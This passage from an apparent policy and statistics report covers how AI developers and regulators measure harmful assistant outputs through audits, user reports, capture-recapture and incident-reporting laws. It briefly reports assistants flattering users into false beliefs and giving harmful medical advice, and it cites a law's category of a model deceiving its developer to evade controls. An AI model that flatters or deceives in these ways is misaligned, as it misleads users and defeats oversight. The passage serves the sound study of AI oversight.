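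A common outcome such as a hospital admission gives more cases to count, but most of them have nothing to do with the assistant. Suppose that 100 in 100,000 users are admitted each year for unrelated mental health problems, and that harmful outputs cause the admission of 1% of the people who receive them. That adds about five admissions per 100,000 users. An update that halved the number of harmful outputs would reduce total admissions from about 105 to 103 per 100,000, and detecting that difference would take about 24 million users in each group for a year. It might be better for the developer to count a more direct effect of the answer, such as whether people stopped a medicine without telling their doctor.

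It would be unethical for a developer to keep half its users on a version it believes is more dangerous just to measure the harm. It could reasonably give an update to a randomly chosen group of users when nobody knows which version is safer, provided that it checks the results as they arrive and stops early if one group does worse.

Existing trials are far smaller. Reiter describes one in which 100 real patients used a Google medical chatbot before an appointment while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a session, though in three cases they added safety information or corrected minor errors. By the rule of three, the rate of sessions serious enough to stop could still be as high as 3%. Because doctors were watching, the trial is also a poor guide to what happens when someone uses a chatbot alone at home. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials that found no discernible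 long-term benefit to psychosocial health from sustained AI use. Trials of this kind can measure changes in mood, but in a four-week trial with 1,000 people in each group, we would expect only about 0.02 new psychotic disorders per group.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, reviewed chatbots and mental health in a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight*. It reported that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Some companies say they have run or are running randomised trials of chatbots designed for that purpose, but experts say in the *Spotlight* that the field needs better studies, much as Østergaard told his university. Even good trials of those products wouldn't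 show whether general assistants like ChatGPT are safe, and many more people use general assistants for emotional support, without any clinician involved.

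## Random audits and user reports compared

Injuries come to light slowly, if at all, so from week to week a developer depends mainly on random audits and user reports of harmful outputs. A simple calculation shows which brings in more cases. Let p be the share of conversations that contain a harmful output. An audit of n conversations, by a grader with sensitivity s, finds about

n × p × s

cases, ignoring false alarms. If the whole service handles N conversations and users report a share r of the harmful outputs, the developer receives about

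N × p × r

real reports. Since p appears in both, it cancels out. Reports bring in more cases whenever N × r is larger than n × s, however rare the harm is.

For the example service, an audit of 100,000 conversations with 80% sensitivity finds 0.8 cases on average. Users hold a billion conversations a week, so user reports find more cases than the audit if people report more than one in 12,500 harmful outputs. They report one in 100, or 100 cases a week. An audit would have to cover 12.5 million conversations to find as many.

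But the audit's cases can give a rate on their own, while reports can't unless the developer knows what share of cases people report.

### The work of sorting reports

Each week the developer has to separate 100 real reports from about 1,000 mistaken ones. Checking a report might take ten minutes, because the reviewer has to work out what the user is objecting to, while reading a conversation from an audit takes one minute. The table shows the work needed to find one real case. The flagged conversations in the table come from a grader with 78% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate.

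| Source | Items per real case | Hours per real case |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, if people report 1% of cases | 11 | 1.8 |
| Reports, if people report 0.1% | 101 | 17 |
| Reports, if people report 0.01% | 1,001 | 167 |
| Conversations that the grader flagged | 1,283 | 21 |
| Random conversations | 100,000 | 1,667 |

Finding harmful outputs through user reports takes the least time until the reporting rate falls to about 0.08%. Below that, reading flagged conversations takes less time, because users send fewer real reports but continue to send mistaken ones.

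### Three kinds of harm

The reporting rate and the grader's sensitivity depend on the type of harm. The figures in this table are invented, but they illustrate how differently the two methods can perform.

| | Obvious dangerous instruction | Persuasive false medical advice | Flattery the user enjoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a week | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Grader's sensitivity | 95% | 60% | 40% |
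| Reporting rate | 5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Cases found by auditing 100,000 conversations | 0.95 | 0.6 | 40 |
| Real reports a week | 500 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an AI tells a user to mix bleach with ammonia. Many people would recognize that this is dangerous, and some of them would complain. The audit has a 39% chance of finding no cases, so user reports are a much better way to discover this problem.

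False medical advice is harder to detect with either audits or user reports. Someone who believes the advice has no reason to report it, and the ten real reports would be mixed in with 1,000 mistaken ones. In an audit, the grader may believe the advice too. If the grader catches 60% of cases, an audit would need about 16 million conversations to estimate the rate to within 20%.

The audit does better on flattery, mostly because flattery is common in this example and hardly anyone objects to it. In Claude conversations that could give users false beliefs, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude usually agreed in a flattering way and seldom invented facts. Most of the users sought this agreement and built on it, and few tested it against reality. But flattery is difficult to grade. In a related experiment, the researchers' grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent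 difference. It also gave different verdicts on replies with identical advice because one of them added something like "but you know best".

Collecting more reports wouldn't show how common the flattery is. A better report button might double the number of reports from 10 a week to 20, and waiting a year would bring in hundreds. But if the reporting rate could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in a million, 500 reports could mean 5 million cases or 500 million. The few people who complain are also unusual, since they saw through the flattery. Even a complete lack of reports wouldn't show that no conversations were affected.

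Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used both methods. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has taken daily samples of the content people saw for over a year. A language model labels each sample, and Pinterest estimates what share of views went to content that broke each policy. Across policies, this share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. The researchers don't publish the correlation, but they note that some users don't report content they went looking for. Users who enjoy an AI's flattery may similarly not report it.

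Pinterest oversamples posts that its safety models rate as risky, then gives those posts less weight in the estimate. In three policy areas, this made violating posts 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. With 10,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect a 5% change in one area's weekly average. By the usual formula, that takes about 800 violations in each day's sample, so the content must be far more common than one view in 100,000. In many areas, though, the labelling model's judgement and shifts in the topics people saw caused more of the daily changes than sampling error did, and labelling more posts wouldn't fix either.

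### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate a total from two incomplete lists of cases. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the marked fish probably make up about a tenth of the population. With n₁ cases on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both, the formula is

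estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, apply this idea to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported 64 confirmed recurrences. Investigators also picked 200 of the patients at random, read their medical records and found 31 recurrences. The hospitals had reported 12 of these 31, or 39%. If they reported 39% of all recurrences, the total is 64 × 31/12, or about 165.

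The French study *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* gives the conditions the formula requires. Both lists must contain only real cases, defined the same way and drawn from the same place and period. The population must not change, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a list. Investigators must recognise every case that appears on both lists, and the lists must be independent.

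Even careful reviewers may define the same outcome differently. In Atlanta, the hospitals' confirmed list included three more patients from the random sample, but the reviewers of that sample decided that these patients' cancer hadn't returned. Counting those three as recurrences would lower the estimate from 165 to 152.

Matching errors can do more damage. If investigators miss half of the cases that appear on both lists, the estimate doubles. *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women* describes how officials in Taiwan compared reports of miscarriage after flu vaccination with medical records. They matched patients by identity number but let the dates differ by up to a week, because people misremember. A developer could match a report exactly if the user attached the transcript, but not if a relative described the conversation from memory.

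Independence is the hardest condition to meet with two sets of reports. Suppose people affected by the example service can complain to the developer or to a regulator. Only 2,000 of the 10,000 people affected notice anything wrong, and each office hears from a random 5% of those 2,000. Each office then has 100 reports, with about five people on both lists. The formula gives 100 × 100/5, or 2,000, which is the number of people who noticed and leaves out the other 8,000.

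The same problem could affect a French estimate of kidney injuries caused by medicines. According to *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, researchers who followed a group of patients identified 75% of these injuries, while voluntary reports identified 6.1%. If doctors mostly reported the injuries that were also easiest for the researchers to identify, the true total would be larger than estimated and both percentages would be too high.

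A random audit solves this problem because it selects conversations by chance, so it is as likely to include an unreported case as a reported one. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends choosing the sample after voluntary reporting has closed, so that being selected doesn't change people's behaviour. The method also requires that very few people refuse to take part. For an AI developer, conversations that users have deleted or excluded from review count as refusals.

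Investigators who know what share of the population they sampled can also improve on the classic formula. If that share is ψ, *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives

estimated total = reported cases + (audited cases that nobody reported)/ψ.

In Atlanta, the 64 reported cases were already known, so investigators had to estimate only the rest. Doerfler and colleagues compared a version of this formula with two alternatives:

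| Method | Estimated recurrences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 159.5 | 118 to 210 |
| Overlap between the lists, with a correction for small numbers | 159.0 | 120 to 263 |
| Reported cases plus an estimate of the unreported ones | 161.5 | 130 to 204 |

### When almost nobody reports

Atlanta's hospitals reported 39% of the recurrences, while users report only 0.1% of the false medical advice in the invented example. An audit of 6.5 million conversations with 60% sensitivity would find about 39 cases of that advice, and users would have reported an average of 0.04 of them. The audit and the user reports have a 96% chance of sharing no cases, in which case the classic formula divides by zero.

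The usual correction for small numbers avoids dividing by zero:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

With ten reports, 39 audited cases and no overlap, the corrected formula estimates 439 cases when the true total is 10,000. Doerfler and colleagues found a milder underestimate in simulations. When there were 13 true cases and the audit covered a tenth of the population, the formula's estimates averaged 8.3.

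Adding the reported cases to an estimate of the unreported ones still works. The audit covers 0.65% of conversations and has 60% sensitivity, so it would catch 0.39% of all cases, and the estimate is 10 + 39/0.0039, or 10,010. Only ten of those cases come from reports, so including them would narrow the interval by less than 0.1%, compared with about a fifth in Atlanta.

The developer can still estimate the reporting rate if none of the 39 audited cases appears among the reports. The rule of three then shows only that people report less than about 8% of cases, but dividing the ten confirmed reports by the audit's estimate of 10,000 cases gives a rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.14%. For this calculation, the developer needs an accurate figure for the grader's sensitivity, and both counts must cover the same conversations. If the audit leaves out temporary chats, the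 developer has to leave out reports about them too.

Tracing audited cases into a reporting system works better when harm is common. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, reviewed the records of 770 randomly chosen hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. It found 299 harm events and, for its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, asked the hospitals whether they had recorded them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals answered for 266 events. They had recorded 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the rest were unclear. Hospitals were no more likely to have recorded severe events than temporary ones. In 46% of the missed cases, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm.

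An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, put the share at 14%. The newer figure also includes events that hospitals found by reviewing records or monitoring patients, so the increase doesn't show that staff have started reporting more. The method also depends on harm being frequent. A sample of 770 conversations from the example service would almost certainly contain no harmful outputs to trace.

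### Asking users directly

Surveys can reach people who noticed a problem but never reported it. Australia's communications regulator, ACMA (2023), studied harmful content on digital platforms with a randomly recruited panel. It first surveyed 4,412 people to learn how common exposure was and how many people it would need to survey about reporting. If 4,412 users of the example service answered questions about the past year, about 23 would have received a harmful output and five of them would have noticed. Probably none of the five would have reported it, so such a survey couldn't measure the reporting rate.

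Instagram has surveyed users about more common problems. An internal document published by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, describes asking a random sample about 22 kinds of bad experience. Instagram already had user reports, app reviews and social media posts, but found them hard to compare because it collected and weighted each differently. The survey also covered bad experiences that broke no rules.

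A survey of random users still misses people who don't realise that anything went wrong. The developer could instead contact the people whose conversations the audit had found to be harmful. If all 39 replied and about eight (20%) said they had noticed a problem, the 95% interval for the share who noticed would run from about 11% to 36%. Even this imprecise estimate would show whether people mostly fail to notice the harm or notice it and stay silent. However, the developer would have to admit that someone had reviewed their conversations, and would need to warn anyone still following dangerous advice before sending a questionnaire.

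### A combined procedure

Reports are good at suggesting what to look for, and audits are good at measuring how often it happens. A developer can therefore use them in turn:

| Step | Output | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Group user reports and investigate them | A definition of a type of harm | People don't report harm that they don't notice or that they enjoy |
| Build a grader for that type | A grader with measured error rates | The grader recognises only the obvious cases that people report |
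| Run a random audit | A rate with a confidence interval | The audit finds too few cases or can't reach the conversations where harm occurs |
| Divide confirmed reports by the audit's estimated total | A reporting rate for that type | Publicity or a new report button changes the rate |

Reports can suggest a new type of harm before anyone can measure it. Dai and colleagues describe a study of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to increase substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. An analyst could have spotted the change almost as it happened. The posts couldn't show how many people used ChatGPT this way, or whether it hurt them, but they would have been a good reason to build a grader and find out.

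Testing the grader only on reported cases can overstate its sensitivity, because the reports are biased toward obvious harms. In the earlier example, half of the harmful outputs are obvious, but that half accounts for 95% of reports. A grader that catches 95% of obvious cases and 30% of subtle ones has a true sensitivity of 62.5%. On reported cases alone, its sensitivity would appear to be 92%. Using that figure to correct the audit would give an estimate of about 6,800 harmful outputs instead of 10,000. The developer should also test the grader on cases that reviewers find among random conversations, or on subtle examples that specialists write.

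Two-phase sampling can reduce the number of conversations that people have to read in an audit. Repeating the audit can help explain a later change in reports. If confirmed reports of false medical advice doubled, another audit of 6.5 million conversations would find about 78 cases if the advice had become twice as common, but about 39 if people were only reporting it more often. That difference is too large to be due to chance.

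Because the procedure starts with reports, a developer following it would never look for a harm that nobody complains about. The developer could also have specialists read some random conversations without telling them what to look for. In 1,000 conversations, they would find about one case of the flattery in the example, but they would almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in 100,000.

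## What regulators and outside auditors can see

Developers can compare random audits with user reports because they have both, along with the transcripts and the total number of conversations. Regulators, journalists and university researchers usually have none of these. The developer also decides what counts as a harmful output and which results to publish. When OpenAI announced that substandard replies to people in distress had fallen by 65%, outsiders couldn't work out how many such replies remained.

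Governments have the same problem with other AI risks. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned publicly about biosecurity risks in 2023, but that the company didn't release the internal studies behind the warning.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. One of them, Article 73, applies to "high-risk" AI systems, mainly those in regulated products or in sensitive uses such as biometric identification. One person's death or serious injury counts as a serious incident. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the supplier must tell a national authority as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the supplier, or an organisation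 that uses the system, becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

A general assistant that answers a question about salt probably isn't a high-risk system, so Article 73 wouldn't cover a case like the bromide poisoning. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may not cover anything yet. In July the European Union postponed most of the high-risk rules, until December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products. These include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so companies could argue that they have nothing to report until then. Companies that build both a model and the assistant that runs on it will eventually report to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

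The second duty, in Article 55, matters more for assistants. It applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other suitable means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

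The code's safety chapter, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives signatories 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious physical or mental harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. If a man in Lyon poisoned himself with bromide on an assistant's advice and survived with serious harm, a developer that had signed the code would have to report it within 15 days of learning of the assistant's role. His doctors might never tell the developer, in which case the 15 days would never start.

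Signatories to the code agree to look for cases in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. A developer that did this would have found the bromide case once a medical journal published it, but not a similar case that no doctor wrote up. Signatories must also consider the code's listed methods for monitoring a model in use, such as collecting user feedback and analysing logs while protecting privacy, but they don't have to run a random audit.

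A report under the code describes the harm, the chain of events and, eventually, the outputs that contributed to the harm. It also includes any related patterns the developer has noticed, such as near misses. It doesn't have to include the number of conversations, so a regulator who received 12 reports wouldn't know whether they came from a million conversations or a billion.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

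California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the full text, which lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
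- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular type, such as expert help with a biological weapon. If each of the example service's 10,000 weekly harmful outputs put someone in hospital through bad medical advice, the developer would almost certainly not have to report any of them.

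Members of the public can also send reports to the state, but officials are only required to review the ones from developers. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without names.

Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over a continuing relationship. From July 2027, companies that offer them must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22603* (2025). They must also describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports can't identify users, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*.

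The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety because it counts only the times the safeguard worked. Suppose users of a companion chatbot mention suicide in 100,000 conversations a year, and the chatbot refers the user to a crisis line in 95,000 of them. If an update cut that to 60,000, the published figure would fall by more than a third, and a reader might conclude that fewer users were in distress.

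An earlier draft of California's SB 243 would have produced more useful figures. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version that required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, including when the chatbot had prompted them. It also required regular outside audits and a public summary of the findings. Legislators removed both requirements before the bill became law. According to LegiScan's *CA SB243*, the final version lets people sue if a company's violation injures them. A lawsuit might bring out transcripts that the yearly report doesn't include.

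New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's SB 53 more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendments in March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But the 72 hours start only when the developer has determined that an incident occurred (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025).

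| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does one user's injury from a bad answer count? | What starts the deadline | Total use required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In force, but the definition of high-risk isn't | Yes, if serious and the system is high-risk | Supplier or organisation using the system becomes aware | No |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Yes, if serious | Developer becomes aware of its model's role | No |
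| California SB 53 | In force | Almost never | Developer discovers the incident | No |
| California SB 243 | In force, with yearly reports from July 2027 | No, only crisis referrals | Fixed yearly date | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Almost never | Developer determines that an incident occurred | No |

### The case for adverse-event reporting

Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford University want governments to build a reporting system for AI like the ones for medicines and aircraft. American drug regulation grew out of the deaths of more than 100 people who took an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before selling a drug, and in 1962 it made them report adverse reactions from drugs already on sale.

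The main argument for mandatory reports is that developers know more about their products than regulators do, and the reports give regulators some of that knowledge. A company that assesses its own risks can choose what to emphasise, but it has less choice when an event triggers the report. Reports can also show whether existing laws are adequate before anyone writes new ones.

One proposal would require developers to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and let users and other companies report anything else voluntarily. Keeping the list short limits costs and prevents trivial reports from making serious ones harder to find. The regulator could lengthen the list later, as California did when it added biometric data to its data breach law.

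Companies may hide events that could lead to fines or lawsuits, so Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting those that report promptly and haven't been wilfully negligent. In American aviation, pilots who report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA similarly get some immunity from penalties such as losing their licence.

The comparison with aviation has a weakness, which Gailmard and colleagues partly acknowledge when they note that reports are useful only if people can recognise a reportable event. A pilot who nearly hits another plane usually knows it, while someone who has read persuasive but false medical advice doesn't. They also accept that reports alone can't show how large a risk is, and that a short list of severe events could draw resources towards more speculative harms. Bad answers that injure one person at a time could easily end up in the voluntary tier, where most cases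 would go unreported.

Cost depends on how much the regulator does with each report. If it took over the example service's 1,100 weekly reports, about five full-time staff could sort them at ten minutes each. Investigating the 100 real cases among them, with interviews and medical records, might take 40 hours each and need more than 100 staff. Paying those staff could easily use up the $10 million budget that the US AI Safety Institute had in 2024, and the example service is only one product.

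Mandatory reporting also gives developers a reason not to look for harm, because the deadlines start only when they learn of it. Suppose two assistants each seriously injure 100 users a year. One developer follows up its audits by contacting users and learns of 40 injuries. The other waits for complaints and learns of two. If both report everything they know, the more careful developer will look 20 times as dangerous, and immunity from fines wouldn't protect it from the bad publicity.

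A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to search in the same way and publish the size of the search. Readers could then take into account that one developer found forty injuries by auditing 10 million conversations, while another found two without auditing any. The regulator could also give researchers access to the reports. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a group of American academics who investigated drug reactions from 1998 and found some of them faster than the FDA did alone. California exempts the reports from its public records law, which makes that kind of work harder.

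### Publishing rates from random audits

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose that AI companies publish regular transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each type of harmful output, a company would explain how it defines and detects it, how often users encountered it, and how well its safeguards worked. These reports would give the rate of harmful outputs, which incident reports lack, and wouldn't depend on anyone noticing the harm.

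Narayanan and Kapoor think this is affordable because a company needs to analyse only a small sample, which is true for common failures. If one conversation in 1,000 contained wrong legal advice, a sample of 96,000 would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. But the example service's harmful outputs are 100 times as rare. Even with a very good screen, people would have to review about 850,000 conversations, which is nearly eight years of full-time work for one person. A large developer could afford that, but a university probably couldn't.

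Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to object to the cost of hiring experts and covering many languages. They also expect companies to object that bad results could damage their reputations or lead to lawsuits, and they reply that the reports are meant to expose poor safeguards. Companies may also worry about showing competitors what people use their products for, but Narayanan and Kapoor think more competition would benefit customers.

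A company could still publish a reassuring number by defining "harmful" narrowly. The two estimates of Grok's sexualised images differed partly because they used different definitions. Before the audit, a regulator would have to set the definition and give graders worked examples to follow. If the regulator later changed the definition, the company could publish rates under both versions for a while so that people could still see the trend.

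The company could also leave awkward conversations out of the sample. To prevent this, the regulator could ask for a numbered list of every conversation, without the text, and draw the sample from it at random. Before the draw, the company would have to lock the transcripts, for example by giving the regulator a digital fingerprint of each one that would no longer match if anyone edited the transcript. The regulator should also compare the length of the list with other records, such as bills and server logs, to check for missing conversations.

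Someone independent then has to read the transcripts. Suppose the developer audits 9.6 million conversations that contain 96 harmful outputs, but reports only 48. Rereading 10,000 of the conversations that the developer called harmless would probably turn up nothing, since the 48 hidden cases are spread among millions. The regulator would do better to run its own screen over the whole sample. A screen with 78% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 96,000 conversations, which ten people could read in about a month. They would find about 75 harmful outputs, 27 more than the developer reported.

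The reviewers could work on the developer's premises or on a secure system, and take away only the totals. Some privacy methods that developers use on their own data would also work here, though a regulator who saw only a noisy total couldn't check individual grades.

The EU's AI Office already has most of the powers it would need. The July 2026 amendments let it inspect companies remotely or in person, copy records, order access to AI systems, make companies keep data, and appoint independent auditors. It can impose daily penalties on companies that refuse. These powers apply to assistants whose developer also made the underlying model, and to AI built into very large online platforms.

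But the AI Office has these powers to enforce the AI Act, which doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful answers or require companies to publish their rate. The Office could probably demand transcripts while investigating a suspected breach. It is less clear whether it could demand a random sample every year just to measure the rate.

### What outsiders can learn without the logs

The EU code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the model's written reasoning and, in many cases, a version with fewer safeguards. Signatories generally can't delay publication of the results by more than 30 business days. Evaluators can use this access to test how a model can fail, or to replay public conversations through it. The access doesn't include users' real conversations, so evaluators can't measure how often users see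 those failures.

Researchers can also create test accounts with invented histories. They write a character, chat as that person for days or weeks so that the assistant builds a memory of them, and then ask the question they want to test. They can compare accounts that differ in only one detail to see how that detail affects the answer.

Suppose researchers want to test whether an assistant uses an earlier mention of kidney disease when it recommends a potassium salt substitute. The user mentions the disease in the question itself on half of the accounts, and three weeks earlier on the other half. If the assistant gives a warning 90% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second, a test with about 59 accounts in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small research team could run a test of that size.

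The result would apply to the researchers' invented characters. It wouldn't show how many real users have kidney disease or how they mention it, and researchers tend to choose the subjects that worry them most. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of alerts to parents, for example, testers discussed suicide and self-harm explicitly, whereas real teenagers may hint at them or write about them over several weeks. The testers could also have avoided OpenAI's objection about delays in setting up alerts by linking the accounts to a parent well beforehand.

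Donated conversations come from real people and include whole histories in which slow harm might be visible. The donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* gave about 460 conversations each. At that average, researchers would need about 21,000 donors to expect 96 harmful outputs from the example service, and more because each person's conversations tend to be similar.

Donors also choose whether to take part. If people who had received harmful outputs were half as likely to donate as everyone else, the estimated rate would be about half the true one, no matter how many people donated. They might not donate because they were embarrassed or had already deleted the conversation. The study also excludes casual users, so it would miss someone who asked a single question about a medicine and followed the answer.

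Public outputs, such as Grok's images on X, are easier for researchers to collect than private ones. But most assistants don't post their answers anywhere, so researchers see only what users choose to share, and people are more likely to share a ridiculous answer than one they believed.

### What news reports can track

The AI Incident Database, which takes most of its cases from the media, listed 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Abraham and colleagues tested how well it tracks self-driving car crashes, for which California has much better records. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, and the state penalises companies that fail to report.

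The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the official records listed up to 22 collisions. Companies reported at least one collision in every month that both sources covered, but the database had no incidents in 54% of those months. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12. Allowing for delays of up to six months in news coverage raised it to 0.20 at most, which could still be due to chance.

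Abraham and colleagues also tried a less demanding use of the data. Public health agencies often can't count every case of a disease, but they can judge whether an outbreak is starting, growing or under control. The researchers define six similar phases for AI incidents:

1. no known cases
2. rare cases
3. rapid growth without effective controls
4. a steady high level without effective controls
5. a steady but lower level with controls
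6. rare cases with controls

Each phase suggests a different response, such as watching for early signs or introducing mandatory reports.

Software couldn't identify the phases from news reports either. When the researchers applied the same rules to both sources, they got the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. They then read the reports themselves and identified three turning points: Waymo's arrival on California's roads, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. This is encouraging, but they relied on what they already knew about the industry's history, and no panel of outside experts has repeated the exercise.

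These turning points show when more or fewer cars were on the road, not when each car became safer or more dangerous, which the researchers needed mileage to determine. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat. The number per million miles seemed to fall, but that could be due to chance.

News coverage can also generate more news coverage. A 2026 blog post from the AI Incident Database claimed that fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) had become "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Because the database relies heavily on news stories, someone counting such articles could easily mistake repeated coverage for new evidence.

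The media can reveal a type of harm from AI assistants, as they did with chatbots and delusions, and can sometimes show when it became widely known. They will probably miss an even larger share of cases than they do for cars, because bad answers, unlike car crashes, happen in private.

California's rules for self-driving cars could be a useful model. If developers had to publish the total number of conversations for each version of an assistant, outsiders could at least calculate the rate of known cases per conversation. But while a company usually knows when its car has hit something, an AI developer could miss most of the injuries its assistant causes. Even if it reported every injury it knew of, the rate would then make the assistant look far safer than it was.
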